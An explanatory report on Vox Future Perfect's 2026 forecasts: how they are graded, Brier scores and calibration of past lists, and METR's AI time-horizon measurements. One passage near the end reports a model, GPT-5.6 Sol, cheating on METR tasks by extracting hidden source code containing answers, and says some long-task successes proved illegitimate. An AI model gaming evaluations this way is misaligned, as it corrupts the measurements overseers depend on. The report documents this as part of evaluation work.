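# Vox Future Perfect's predictions for 2026: the AI forecasts and how they turned out

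## The 2026 list and how Vox scores it

Future Perfect is a section of the American news site Vox that covers large social problems and efforts to solve them. Every January 1 since 2020, its staff have published forecasts for the coming year, each with a probability, and every December 31 they grade them. The seventh list, *26 things we think will happen in 2026*, came out on January 1, 2026. Four of its items concern artificial intelligence: the length of task an AI system can complete, a federal AI safety law, an AI-generated number one song, and the share of the world's electricity that data centers use.

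Fourteen writers signed the forecasts, some from Future Perfect and some from other parts of Vox. Bryan Walsh, the editor who introduces the list, says its purpose is "epistemic honesty", meaning openness about what the writers know and how sure they are. In the previous year's scorecard, he wrote that the point of grading is less to keep score than to get better at forecasting. Izzie Ramirez, Future Perfect's deputy editor, said in a January radio discussion, KQED's *What Are Your 2026 Predictions?* (2026), that the staff try to make each forecast "testable and verifiable within the year".

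### The 26 forecasts

The last column gives the status, as of December 6, 2026, of four of the 22 items that are not about AI. A dash means the outcome was not checked for this report, so the item may already be resolved.

| Forecast for 2026 | Probability | Author | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| US drops out of V-Dem's liberal democracies but stays an electoral democracy | 60% | Zack Beauchamp | Came true |
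| Democrats retake at least one house of Congress | 95% | Zack Beauchamp | Came true |
| Education Department keeps at least one major function | 70% | Anna North | Open, likely to come true |
| Supreme Court rules against Trump in the tariffs cases | 70% | Ian Millhiser | – |
| Trump replaces at least one Supreme Court justice | 75% | Ian Millhiser | Open, likely to fail |
| Netanyahu is not Israel's prime minister at year's end | 65% | Zack Beauchamp | – |
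| No agreed Ukraine ceasefire that both sides observe for 30 days | 60% | Joshua Keating | – |
| No full Chinese blockade or declared invasion of Taiwan | 75% | Joshua Keating | – |
| Two more states end single-family-only zoning in most residential areas | 45% | Marina Bolotnikova | – |
| Billionaire wealth exceeds $17 trillion | 85% | Sara Herschander | – |
| US recession | 55% | Bryan Walsh | – |
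| Cage-free share of US eggs does not pass 50 percent | 60% | Kenny Torrella | – |
| At least one state bans lab-grown meat | 60% | Kenny Torrella | – |
| US authorizes mass bird flu vaccination for a major poultry category | 35% | Marina Bolotnikova | – |
| Data centers stay below 3 percent of world electricity demand | 80% | Umair Irfan | AI item |
| Category 5 hurricane makes landfall in the continental US | 10% | Umair Irfan | – |
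| An AI system completes a 16-hour task at least half the time | 75% | Sigal Samuel | AI item |
| No comprehensive federal AI safety law | 90% | Sigal Samuel | AI item |
| A primarily AI-generated song tops the Billboard Hot 100 | 60% | Bryan Walsh | AI item |
| Elon Musk leaves the Giving Pledge | 55% | Sara Herschander | – |
| Satellite collision in low Earth orbit | 75% | Shayna Korol | – |
| US approves a fully synthetic, small-molecule GLP-1 pill | 70% | Pratik Pawar | – |
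| Robert F. Kennedy Jr. is still health secretary at year's end | 60% | Anna North | – |
| World Health Organization withdraws US measles elimination status | 75% | Dylan Scott | – |
| Beyoncé releases a rock album | 55% | Marina Bolotnikova | – |
| Jacob Elordi gets an Oscar nomination for *Frankenstein* | 70% | Izzie Ramirez | – |

Nineteen of the 26 probabilities are between 55 and 75 percent, and only three are below 50. Several writers forecast that something will *not* happen. This doesn't affect the scoring, because a 90 percent chance of no AI safety law is the same forecast as a 10 percent chance of one.

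How easy a forecast is to grade depends on how precisely it defines its terms. Bolotnikova names the charts, streaming services and reviewers whose labels would make a Beyoncé album "rock". Torrella counts a temporary ban on lab-grown meat as a ban, and his egg forecast runs only to the end of September, although its headline mentions the whole year. Korol's satellite forecast is less specific. It discusses crashes between satellites and crashes with debris, but does not say whether a hit from a small fragment would count.

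### Where four of the non-AI items stand

Beauchamp's forecast about American democracy relied on V-Dem (Varieties of Democracy), a project based at the University of Gothenburg that rates countries with the help of more than 4,200 scholars and other experts. V-Dem defines an electoral democracy as one with free, fair and recurring elections, universal suffrage and reasonable freedom for parties and the media. A liberal democracy also has effective checks on the executive and a strong rule of law. Nord, Altman and colleagues (2026) found in *Democracy Report 2026* that the United States had lost its liberal status for the first time in over 50 years, while the electoral components of its democracy remained stable. Democracy Without Borders' *V-Dem report finds global democracy is back at 1978 levels* and Verfassungsblog's *Losing Liberal Democracy* give the new category as electoral democracy,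 so both halves of the forecast came true. V-Dem released the ratings on March 17, but they describe 2025, so Beauchamp was predicting how the experts would score events that were already over when he wrote.

Beauchamp's forecast on Congress, which he gave a 95 percent chance, came true, and Democrats won more than it required. They won the Senate on election night (PBS News, *Democrats take control of the Senate after winning key midterm races*, 2026) and the House soon afterwards (MPR News, *Democrats win the U.S. House and take unified control of Congress*, 2026). Beauchamp had thought winning the House was close to certain and winning the Senate would be much harder.

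The Supreme Court forecast looks likely to fail. Millhiser reasoned that Justice Samuel Alito, then 75 and whom he considered the Court's most committed partisan, would want to leave while a Republican Senate could still confirm a like-minded successor. In August, Alito said he would stay for another term, as ABC News' *Justice Samuel Alito confirms he's staying on the Supreme Court* (2026) reported. In October, Roll Call's *Replacing Alito on the court?* (2026) raised the possibility that a Democratic Senate would hold any vacancy open. Political Wire's *Alito Will Not Retire From Supreme Court Immediately* (2026) cites a New York Times report that, even after the Republican defeat, Alito was telling people close to him that he did not intend to retire immediately. Republicans hold the Senate until January, so the forecast could still come true if a seat opened suddenly and the Senate confirmed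 a successor very quickly, but there is no sign that this will happen.

North's forecast about the Education Department will probably come true, though one of her reasons has not held up. She noted that Republican lawmakers were uneasy about moving special education to another department, which the administration had not yet done. It did so in June, according to ABC News' *Trump ramps up Education Department's dismantling* (2026). The Department of Health and Human Services is to administer the special education programs, and the Justice Department is to handle civil rights enforcement. But Miranda (2026), in *Trump administration further guts U.S. Education Department*, explained that only Congress can abolish the Education Department, which says it will keep performing every duty the law requires of it. In September the administration was still pushing for closure while praising the department's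 help for states, according to Lieberman (2026), in *Trump Admin. Touts Ed. Dept.'s Help for States*. North's forecast does not define "major function", so where one department runs a program and another keeps the legal responsibility, a grader could argue either way about which one has the function.

### Two economic forecasts that lean on AI

Walsh put the chance of a US recession at 55 percent. He lists three possible triggers: the AI bubble popping, trade policy finally hurting the economy, and a major international crisis. He gives no separate odds for each, so a recession would not by itself show that he was right about AI. Twelve US recessions began between 1946 and 2020, or about one every six years. Walsh's estimate is more than triple that rate, and he supports it with a list of risks, most of which could be cited in any year.

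Walsh's scoring rule is more careful. A recession counts if the National Bureau of Economic Research, the private body whose committee dates American recessions, says that one began in 2026. Because the committee is slow, he adds a fallback: if it has not ruled by the time Vox grades the list, two consecutive quarters of shrinking real GDP (output adjusted for inflation) in 2026 will count. Fourth-quarter figures do not appear until the following year, so Vox will have at most three quarters of data on December 31. The fallback would therefore miss a recession that began in the summer or autumn, even if the committee later confirmed it.

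Herschander gave 85 percent to the forecast that the world's billionaires would be worth more than $17 trillion in total, as counted in the Swiss bank UBS's annual *Billionaire Ambitions* report. The previous total was $15.8 trillion, so it would have to grow by about 7.6 percent. She credits the AI boom with many of the new fortunes, alongside large inheritances, and expects the rich to get richer "as long as nobody bursts their bubble". Billionaires lost about $2 trillion in 2022, when stock markets dropped.

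The two forecasts fit together poorly. If a recession has a 55 percent chance and wealth above $17 trillion has an 85 percent chance, the chance of both must be at least 40 percent (55 plus 85, minus 100). Billionaire wealth would still have to exceed $17 trillion in nearly three quarters of the cases where a recession happens. That is possible if the downturn is mild or starts after UBS has measured the wealth. It is hard to reconcile with a recession that begins with a crash in AI stocks, the first trigger on Walsh's list. The writers worked separately and nobody at Vox presents the list as a single coherent forecast, but readers who take all the numbers at face value should know that some of them are in tension.

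### Correct, incorrect, undecided

Walsh set out the grading rule in Vox's *The 19 predictions that came true in 2025* (2025). In his introduction to the 2026 list, he promises another report card but does not announce a new method. A forecast above 50 percent is a "correct call" if the event happens and an "incorrect call" if it does not. The grades are reversed for forecasts below 50 percent, so Irfan's 10 percent forecast for a Category 5 landfall is correct if no Category 5 storm makes landfall. If Vox cannot resolve a forecast, for instance because the government has delayed a report, it grades the forecast "undecided" and counts it as half a win in the overall percentage.

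The rule is easy to follow, but it ignores most of the information in the probabilities. Walsh's 55 percent forecast on a recession and Beauchamp's 95 percent forecast on Congress gain or lose the same amount of credit, although being wrong at 95 percent is a far worse mistake. The rule also gives writers no reason to report the probability they believe, because someone who thinks an event has a 60 percent chance can write 51 or 99 percent and get the same grade.

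It also makes the final tally easy to misread. If every probability on the 2026 list were exactly right, the expected number of correct calls would be about 18 out of 26, counting a call as correct when the writer gave the actual outcome more than a 50 percent chance. Eight misses would therefore be consistent with accurate probabilities. A tally of 25 would suggest either good luck or probabilities that were too close to 50 percent.

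### Calibration and the Brier score

Two standard tools recover the information that the rule discards. One is calibration, the match between stated probabilities and how often the predicted events happen. When a well-calibrated forecaster gives events a 75 percent chance, about three quarters of them happen. Calibration alone does not make a forecaster useful. Someone who answers 50 percent to every question is perfectly calibrated if half the events occur, but those forecasts don't distinguish likely events from unlikely ones.

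The Brier score, named after the meteorologist Glenn Brier, takes in both accuracy and boldness. For each forecast, write the outcome as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, subtract it from the stated probability, and square the difference. The score for a list is the average:

Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (pᵢ − oᵢ)²

Here N is the number of forecasts, pᵢ is the probability given to event i, and oᵢ is its outcome. Lower scores are better. A 75 percent forecast scores (0.75 − 1)² = 0.0625 if it comes true and (0.75 − 0)² = 0.5625 if it fails. A forecaster who always says 50 percent scores 0.25 whatever happens.

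| Stated probability | Score if it happens | Score if it does not |
|---|---|---|
| 55% | 0.2025 | 0.3025 |
| 75% | 0.0625 | 0.5625 |
| 95% | 0.0025 | 0.9025 |

Because the score squares the error, a forecaster does best by stating the probability she believes. If the true chance of an event is q and she states p, her expected score is q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p², which is lowest, and therefore best, when p equals q.

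Vox counts each of Beauchamp's two successes as one correct call. Under the Brier score, his Congress forecast gets a penalty of 0.0025 and his V-Dem forecast gets 0.16, because he was much less sure of the V-Dem forecast. Millhiser's 75 percent forecast on the Supreme Court would get a penalty of 0.5625 if no justice is replaced by December 31.

The 2026 list cannot be expected to score very well because so many of its probabilities are near the middle. Even if every probability were exactly right, the expected Brier score would be about 0.20, not far below the 0.25 that anyone can get by answering 50 percent throughout. Calibration is even harder to judge from a single year. Five items have a probability of 75 percent, and if that figure is right for all of them and they are independent, all five will come true about 24 percent of the time. Five correct predictions out of five would therefore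 be weak evidence about whether 75 percent was right, and testing calibration properly would take several years of lists.

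## How accurate the earlier lists were

By Vox's own count, its staff got about 59 percent of their predictions right for 2021, 64 percent for 2022 and 80 percent for 2025. The table below is blank for 2020, 2023 and 2024 because no copy of those scorecards turned up.

| List | Vox's tally | Winning percentage |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | Not found | – |
| 2021 | 13 of 22 right | .591 |
| 2022 | 12 right, 2 partly right, 6 wrong | .636 |
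| 2023 | Not found | – |
| 2024 | Not found | – |
| 2025 | 19 correct, 4 incorrect, 2 undecided | .800 |

The 2021 figure comes from *22 predictions we made in 2021, and the 13 we got right* (Matthews, Samuel and Piper, 2021). The 2022 totals in the introduction to *22 predictions we made in 2022, and the 6 we got wrong* (Walsh, 2022) need correcting, because they add up to 20 instead of 22. The grades beside the individual items are 14 right, one "partially right", one "probably right" and six wrong. If Vox had counted the two hedged grades as half a win each, as it did with undecided items in 2025, the 2022 figure would have been .682.

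### The 2025 list in numbers

Vox printed a probability and a grade for all 25 items on the 2025 list, which is enough to work out its Brier score.

| Forecast for 2025 | Probability | Happened? | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Congress passes a major tariff bill | 20% | No | 0.0400 |
| Trump dissolves the Education Department | 5% | No | 0.0025 |
| Affordable Care Act repealed | 30% | No | 0.0900 |
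| Jerome Powell no longer Fed chair | 10% | No | 0.0100 |
| Trump has a positive favorability rating | 25% | No | 0.0625 |
| Musk and Trump still friends | 40% | No | 0.1600 |
| US car crash deaths for 2024 below 40,000 | 70% | Yes | 0.0900 |
| Netanyahu still prime minister at the end of November | 75% | Yes | 0.0625 |
| Argentine inflation below 30 percent | 20% | Undecided | – |
| Ceasefire in Ukraine | 75% | No | 0.5625 |
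| Iran gets nuclear weapons | 30% | No | 0.0900 |
| WHO declares an H5N1 bird flu pandemic | 25% | No | 0.0625 |
| A major lab claims artificial general intelligence | 30% | No | 0.0900 |
| Electric cars pass 10 percent of new US car sales | 65% | Yes | 0.1225 |
| Bitcoin reaches $200,000 | 70% | No | 0.4900 |
| Musk still the world's richest person | 55% | Yes | 0.2025 |
| New psychedelic therapy application to the FDA | 20% | No | 0.0400 |
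| Dietary guidelines warn against ultra-processed food | 30% | Undecided | – |
| Livestock antibiotic sales rose at least 0.5 percent in 2024 | 55% | Yes | 0.2025 |
| Bird flu kills at least 30 million farmed birds | 60% | Yes | 0.1600 |
| Congress does not overturn California's Proposition 12 | 65% | Yes | 0.1225 |
| Another state bans lab-grown meat | 80% | Yes | 0.0400 |
| Betting scandal leads to an All-Star's suspension | 30% | Yes | 0.4900 |
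| Max Verstappen wins the Formula 1 title | 60% | No | 0.3600 |
| Charli XCX wins a Grammy for *Brat* | 90% | Yes | 0.0100 |

The 23 penalties add up to 3.56, so the Brier score is 0.155, clearly better than the 0.25 a forecaster would get by answering 50 percent every time. The four misses account for more than half of the total penalty.

On average the staff put 72 percent on the outcome they favored, and they were right 83 percent of the time. If every probability had been accurate, they would have been expected to get 16 or 17 calls right, with a Brier score of about 0.19. The staff therefore look a little too cautious, and some of them thought so. Kenny Torrella had given a "timid" 55 percent to a rise of at least 0.5 percent in antibiotic sales, which rose by 15.8 percent. Still, if the probabilities were accurate and the events independent, luck alone would produce 19 or more correct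 calls nearly one time in five.

The list was also fairly easy to score well on. Ten of the 19 correct forecasts gave an event less than a 50 percent chance, and most of these were dramatic events that did not happen, such as a bird flu pandemic or the repeal of the Affordable Care Act. Two of the four misses, on bitcoin and Ukraine, came from predicting a big change. Walsh said afterwards that he had given too much weight to war-weariness in Ukraine and too little to how badly each side wanted to avoid losing.

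The score also depends on a few judgment calls. Emmanuel Clase, a baseball pitcher whom police arrested over an alleged betting scheme, was formally on "nondisciplinary paid leave". Dylan Scott, who wrote the forecast, considered this effectively a suspension and graded himself wrong. If he had read the forecast literally, Vox would have had 20 correct forecasts and a Brier score of 0.138. The Argentine forecast could also have turned out right or wrong, since annual inflation was 31.3 percent in October. Including it would give a Brier score of 0.150 if inflation stayed above 30 percent and 0.175 if it fell below.

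### The 2022 list did much worse

The 2022 scorecard has the same information, but the result is much worse. Without the two items that have hedged grades, the Brier score for the other 20 is 0.230, barely better than answering 50 percent for every item.

The staff's overall confidence that year almost exactly matched their accuracy. They gave the outcomes they favored an average probability of 70 percent and were right on 14 of 20, also 70 percent. But some of their most confident forecasts failed. Dylan Matthews, who wrote many of the early predictions, gave a 95 percent chance that Democrats would lose both houses of Congress in the 2022 midterms. Democrats kept the Senate, and this one miss accounts for a fifth of the list's total penalty. Matthews also gave an 80 percent chance that inflation would average under 3 percent. By the measure he had chosen, it averaged 4.97 percent over the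 first three quarters.

His post-mortem on the midterms was good. He thought 95 percent had been about right for the House alone, but he had given those odds to both chambers changing hands. Zack Beauchamp's 95 percent forecast for the 2026 midterms was safer because it only required Democrats to win one chamber.

The inflation miss made Matthews more careful too. In Walsh (2023), *23 things we think will happen in 2023*, he gave only 60 percent to inflation above 3 percent and said he would be less confident than the year before. Walsh gave 70 percent to a US recession in 2023, citing rising interest rates and striking agreement among economists and executives that one was coming. No recession began that year. For 2026 he again considers a recession more likely than not, though at a lower 55 percent.

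The improvement from 0.230 to 0.155 is not proof that the staff became better forecasters, because the questions were different and a list with more far-fetched events is easier to score well on. The 2025 list had 13 items with a probability below 50 percent, and the 2022 list had none.

### What 43 forecasts can show about calibration

In his introduction to the 2023 list, Walsh wrote that the staff expect four out of five predictions made at 80 percent confidence to come true. The 2022 list had five such predictions, and four came true, counting the prediction that 2022 would be warmer than 2021, which was graded "probably right."

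The 2022 and 2025 lists together have 43 clearly graded items. The table groups them by confidence in the outcome the writer thought more likely, so a 20 percent forecast counts as 80 percent confidence that the event would not happen.

| Confidence in the favored outcome | Forecasts | Average confidence | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55–65% | 17 | 59% | 13 (76%) |
| 70–75% | 13 | 72% | 9 (69%) |
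| 80–95% | 13 | 85% | 11 (85%) |
| All | 43 | 71% | 33 (77%) |

These results don't suggest serious overconfidence. The most confident forecasts came true as often as their stated probabilities implied, and the least confident came true more often. But with only 13 forecasts, luck can change the hit rate a lot. If each forecast had exactly an 85 percent chance of being right, there would be about a 97 percent chance of getting between 9 and 13 right, which is a hit rate of 69 to 100 percent.

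If events Vox rates at 75 percent happened only 65 percent of the time, a conventional statistical test would need more than 150 such forecasts to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. The two lists together contain six. Pooling forecasts with different probabilities helps, but it can hide errors that cancel out, as it does for the 2022 list. The forecasts are also not fully independent. Five of the 2022 forecasts depended on the course of the Covid pandemic or the response to it, and one misjudgment about a pandemic, or about Trump in 2025, can make several forecasts inaccurate at once.

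### Comparison with Metaculus

Comparing two forecasters on the same questions avoids some of these problems, because neither can gain from an easier list. Metaculus, a site where users give probabilities for future events, has provided such a comparison from early on. Metaculus' *Future Perfect 2020 Series* (2020) turned the forecasts by Matthews, Sigal Samuel and Kelsey Piper into questions for the site's users, with Future Perfect's approval. It also links to a Vox article grading predictions for 2019, although Vox counts the annual series from 2020. Metaculus (2021) did the same the following year, and the Metaculus user christian (2022) posted a page for the next list, *Vox Future Perfect Predictions for 2022*.

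For 2025 the arrangement became a formal partnership. Metaculus ran a tournament with a $2,500 prize pool, and Vox printed the Metaculus users' combined probability (the community forecast) beside most of its own predictions. On the roughly 20 resolved predictions with a comparable community forecast, the Vox staff's Brier score was about 0.154 and the community's was about 0.093.

The gap between Vox and the Metaculus community is large, at about 1.2 penalty points in total over 20 items, but most of it comes from two questions. The forecasts of a Ukraine ceasefire and of bitcoin at $200,000 together added 1.05 points to Vox's penalty, and Metaculus users were more skeptical of both. A ceasefire in December would have reduced Vox's total penalty by half a point. The 2025 results are therefore decent evidence that the community did better that year, but much weaker evidence about how large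 its advantage would be in another year.

There are reasons to expect some advantage, though. Combining many people's estimates tends to cancel out individual quirks, and Vox's writers have sometimes been wrong when they ignored outside forecasts. In 2022 Matthews gave Jair Bolsonaro a 55 percent chance of re-election in Brazil even though he trailed in the polls. He also gave *Belfast* a 55 percent chance of winning the Oscar for Best Picture, higher than any of the three betting sites he had checked, and both lost. He was right when he adopted the analytics firm Gracenote's prediction that Norway would win the most medals at the Winter Olympics. Outside forecasts can fail too. The Federal Reserve, the Congressional Budget Office and private forecasters all missed the 2022 inflation surge, as did Matthews.

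Another weakness of the comparison is that the two sites' questions do not always match. Vox gave a probability that Elon Musk and Trump would still be friends, judged by whether either publicly disparaged the other at least three times. Metaculus asked almost the opposite question, whether Musk would stop being an adviser to Trump and also face public criticism from him. Subtracting one probability from 100 percent does not give the other, because if only Musk made the insults, the friendship would end under Vox's rule without meeting the Metaculus criteria. On bird flu, Vox's forecast was about a pandemic declaration, while Metaculus asked about a "Public Health Emergency of International Concern", a formal alert that the WHO can issue without a pandemic.

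In 2020, Metaculus had already warned that its question about a US invasion of Iran was stricter than Vox's forecast and that its question about China's internment of Uyghurs was looser. It also planned to settle ambiguous cases on its new questions by following Vox's grading. That keeps the two sets of results consistent, but it lets Vox decide ambiguous cases in a comparison that includes its own forecasts.

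Scott Alexander also made forecasts based on Vox's 22 questions for 2022, in *Predictions For 2022* (2022) on his blog, Astral Codex Ten. He gave himself an 80 percent chance of posting his scores by February 1, 2023, but no score comparing him with Vox on those questions turned up, so it is unclear whether he beat the staff, who had a poor year.

### The earlier AI forecasts

AI was a small part of the first lists. In 2020 the closest forecast was about whether at least three more cities would ban facial recognition. For 2021, the staff predicted that an AI breakthrough would lead to a "game-changing advance in biology", so the grader has to judge what counts as game-changing. The lists from 2022 to 2025 had six forecasts about AI products, discoveries or claims.

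| Year | Forecast | Probability | Outcome | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | AI finds a drug promising enough for clinical trials | 85% | Happened, according to Vox | 0.0225 |
| 2023 | OpenAI releases GPT-4 | 60% | Happened | 0.1600 |
| 2023 | A company knowingly releases a biased image or video model | 90% | Happened | 0.0100 |
| 2024 | OpenAI releases "ChatGPT-5" by the end of November | 75% | Did not happen | 0.5625 |
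| 2024 | Waymo expands to a new city | 80% | Probably happened | 0.0400 |
| 2025 | A major lab claims artificial general intelligence | 30% | Did not happen | 0.0900 |

The average penalty is about 0.15, close to the score for the whole 2025 list. Five of the six forecasts gave the actual outcome a probability above 50 percent.

Samuel's drug forecast covered both new drugs and new uses for old ones. Her 85 percent was well supported, since she could name four AI drug discoveries from 2020 and 2021. If discoveries occur at random, averaging two a year, the chance of at least one in the next year is about 86 percent, and she believed the pace was increasing. In the scorecard she cited a Covid-19 treatment candidate from Insilico Medicine, whose chief scientific officer said the company was working to get the molecule into trials quickly. The candidate had not yet entered a trial, but the forecast's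 standard of "promising enough" did not require it to. A forecast that a drug would start trials or win approval would have been a harder test.

Matthews was less sure that OpenAI would release GPT-4, its next language model, in 2023. The gaps between releases had been getting longer, but journalists were reporting rumors that a launch was near. He gave the rumors "some weight" and put the probability at 60 percent. OpenAI released the model in March 2023.

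Samuel gave a 90 percent chance that a company would knowingly release a biased model, and the forecast had unusually detailed criteria. A company would count as having "knowingly" released one if it acknowledged the bias in its documentation, or if it trained the model on data already notorious for bias. Experts or journalists with access would also have to find that the model was biased. Companies had been releasing such models throughout 2022, and she saw strong commercial incentives to continue and no regulation to stop them. OpenAI's DALL-E 3, released in autumn 2023 with documentation that acknowledged biases in its images, fits the description. Because she had given the outcome a high probability, the forecast earned only a small penalty.

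The one clear miss was "ChatGPT-5". OpenAI did not release GPT-5 until August 2025, months after the deadline. It released two other important models in 2024, GPT-4o in May and the reasoning model o1 in September, but called neither of them GPT-5. Matthews had noticed the same problem a year earlier, writing that OpenAI had not considered GPT-3.5 a big enough advance to call it GPT-4. A forecast about a product name depends partly on a company's marketing decisions, so the miss doesn't show that Vox expected AI to improve faster than it did.

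The Waymo forecast is less certain because the driverless taxi company often launches in a city in stages. It opened its Los Angeles service to the general public in November 2024, which probably counts as a new city unless the limited rides it had offered there earlier disqualify it.

The 2025 forecast was about whether a major lab would formally claim to have achieved artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly an AI system that can match people at most intellectual work. Matthews put the chance at 30 percent, and the Metaculus community put it at 20 percent. His long list of companies whose claims would count included Western firms such as Netflix but no Chinese ones. He later called that omission foolish, because the Chinese company DeepSeek startled the industry at the start of the year. It didn't affect the result, since no Western or Chinese lab made the claim. Metaculus did slightly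 better, with a penalty of 0.04 against Vox's 0.09.

In the 2025 scorecard, Matthews wrote that he would be surprised if anyone claimed AGI in 2026 either, but added that the field is "always able to surprise me". He gave no probability, and the question is not on the 2026 list, so Vox will not grade it.

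## The forecast that AI would complete a 16-hour task

Sigal Samuel gave a 75 percent chance that, by the end of 2026, a leading AI system would succeed at least half the time on a task that would take a person 16 hours. She extended the trend in a graph from METR, a nonprofit research group that evaluates AI systems. The graph showed that the length of task AI can complete was doubling every seven months. Its highest point so far was four hours and 49 minutes, for Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.5. Her forecast does not depend on what a company calls its products, unlike the earlier missed forecast about "ChatGPT-5".

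She said she could have gone above 75 percent but held back because slower growth in computing power might delay progress considerably. She also warned against treating the forecast as a prediction about jobs, since the graph covers "very particular tasks" and not everything a person does at work.

### How METR measures a time horizon

The graph plots each model's 50 percent time horizon, a measure that Kwa and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*. The horizon is the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a person. The best models of early 2025, such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a horizon of around 50 minutes.

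To measure it, METR assembles a suite of tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Each task is self-contained and has a result that a computer can check. METR then pays skilled professionals to do the tasks as fast as they can, with the same instructions and tools that the AI will get. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines the length of a task as the geometric mean of the times of successful attempts, so if one person takes four hours and another takes nine, it counts as a six-hour task. Where METR has no reliable human times, it uses expert estimates or the time a tester needed during quality checks.

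Next, the model attempts every task six times, down from about eight in the original study, according to Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*. Software and human reviewers look for runs in which the model cheated, and METR normally counts those as failures.

Finally, METR fits a curve that relates the model's chance of success to the logarithm of task length:

p(success) = σ((log h − log t) × β)

Here t is the time the task takes a human, h is the model's 50 percent time horizon, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) turns any number into a probability. When t equals h, the bracket is zero and the probability is one half, which matches the definition of h. For a model with a four-hour horizon and a β of 0.5, using base-2 logarithms, the predicted success rate is 62 percent on two-hour tasks, 50 percent on four-hour tasks, 38 percent on eight-hour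 tasks and 27 percent on 16-hour tasks.

The hours describe how hard a task is for people, not how long the AI works on it. METR finds that AI agents are usually several times faster than humans on the tasks they complete.

### Did the trend support 75 percent?

Getting from four hours 49 minutes to 16 hours takes 1.73 doublings, or about 12 months at seven months each. Anthropic released Opus 4.5 on November 24, 2025, so the trend Samuel cited would reach 16 hours in late November 2026. METR also needs time to test a new model, and it took more than three weeks to publish its estimate for Opus 4.5. On the seven-month trend alone, the forecast's odds of coming true were close to even.

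But progress had been faster than that for some time. Kwa and colleagues had already noted that the trend might have accelerated in 2024. The time horizon then rose from about 50 minutes in February 2025 to four hours 49 minutes in November, which is roughly two and a half doublings in nine months, or one every three and a half months. Four weeks after Samuel's forecast came out, METR (2026) released Time Horizon 1.1, a revised version of its test suite, and reported doubling times for several periods. The table shows when each rate would lead to 16 hours, starting from Opus 4.5's original score.

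| Doubling time | Period and suite | 16 hours reached |
|---|---|---|
| 196 days | 2019–2025, both suites | Late October 2026 |
| 165 days | Since 2023, old suite | Early September |
| 131 days | Since 2023, new suite | Early July |
| 109 days | Since 2024, old suite | Early June |
| 89 days | Since 2024, new suite | Late April |

The first row uses 196 days, which METR rounds up to seven months, so it gives an earlier date than Samuel's figure would. The faster rates all reach the 16-hour mark months before the deadline. Samuel's forecast also needed only one model to do so, and the highest of several noisy estimates tends to be too high.

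Two weeks later, Ajeya Cotra, an AI forecaster who now works at METR, made a similar forecast with almost the same odds. She expected the longest horizon at the end of 2026 to be about 24 hours, with a 20 percent chance that it would be below roughly 15. Interpolating between those figures gives about a 76 percent chance of 16 hours or more. She had started from the long-run trend, which implied a little under 20 hours, and raised her estimate because growth might have sped up.

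A forecast of 75 percent was sensible, though the seven-month doubling that Samuel gave as her reason does not justify it by itself. In hindsight, both Samuel and Cotra were too cautious. By March, Cotra had decided that her software forecasts were "much too conservative" (*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, 2026).

### METR's 2026 estimates

The table lists the main estimates in order of publication, with 95 percent confidence intervals where available.

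| Published | Model | 50 percent time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| December 19, 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 4 h 49 min (1 h 49 min to 20 h 25 min) |
| January 29, 2026 | Claude Opus 4.5, suite 1.1 | 5 h 20 min (2 h 50 min to 12 h 9 min) |
| February 4 | GPT-5.2 | 6 h 34 min |
| February 20 | GPT-5.3-Codex | About 6.5 h |
| February 20 | Claude Opus 4.6 | About 14.5 h |
| March 3 | Claude Opus 4.6, corrected | About 12 h (5.3 to 66 h) |
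| May 8 | Claude Mythos Preview, early version | Probably 16 h or more |
| June 26 | GPT-5.6 Sol | About 11.3 h (5 to 40 h), no robust estimate |
| November 20 | GPT-6 Astra, expanded suite | About a work week |

The two OpenAI figures for February come from secondary sources: akimakimov's *AGI Progress Journal* for GPT-5.2 and AIgazine for GPT-5.3-Codex. Opus 4.6's score fell because METR corrected a mistake in its curve fitting on March 3, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*.

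Mythos Preview, another Anthropic model, was probably the first to reach 16 hours. The day METR added the model to the graph, it posted a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. METR had not needed such a warning when it added GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro in April. The date is close to what the fastest trend in the earlier table implied.

Samuel's threshold therefore happened to be the point at which METR stopped trusting its own measurements. The January revision had more than doubled the number of tasks that take humans at least eight hours, from 14 to 31, but METR had human completion times for only five of them and used estimates for the rest. Even this larger suite was already "nearly saturated" in February, according to a progress report by METR (2026), meaning the best models could do almost everything in it. When a model fails at very few tasks,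 METR can't tell from the data how much further its ability extends, and the upper end of the confidence interval rises sharply.

Cheating also made it hard to measure the horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model. METR (2026) caught it cheating more often than any other public model it had tested with its standard setup. In one case, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. Its estimated horizon was about 11.3 hours when METR counted cheating as failure, 71 hours (with an interval from 13 to 11,400) when it excluded those runs, and more than 270 hours when it accepted them as successes. METR did not consider any of the three a robust measurement. The problem extends beyond this model. Metavert reports a METR finding that at least 16 percent of apparent successes on tasks longer than eight hours proved illegitimate when reviewers checked them.

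METR finally replaced the suite in November. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presented an updated graph with much longer tasks. According to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), which draws on reporting by The Information, GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can now complete tasks that take a person about a work week. The length of the tasks that models can complete is doubling about every 3.6 months. The slowdown Samuel worried about did not happen, at least on this measure.

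### The verdict under each reading

Samuel's headline and her explanation differ on what would count as success. Under the headline, an AI system only has to complete a single 16-hour task on at least half of its attempts. In the explanation, she predicts that a model will "hit" 16 hours on METR's graph, which means a time horizon fitted to results across the whole suite of tasks.

Under the second, stricter reading, the forecast has come true, pending Vox's grading on December 31. A work week is about 40 hours, two and a half times the threshold. Faisal does not specify the success rate behind that figure, but METR's graph normally shows the 50 percent horizon. If the figure were for the 80 percent horizon, the 50 percent horizon would be even longer. The case was weaker before November, and a strict grader could have called the item undecided in the summer. Opus 4.6 was below the threshold,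 the figure for Sol was unusable, and Mythos Preview was at or beyond the limit of what METR could measure.

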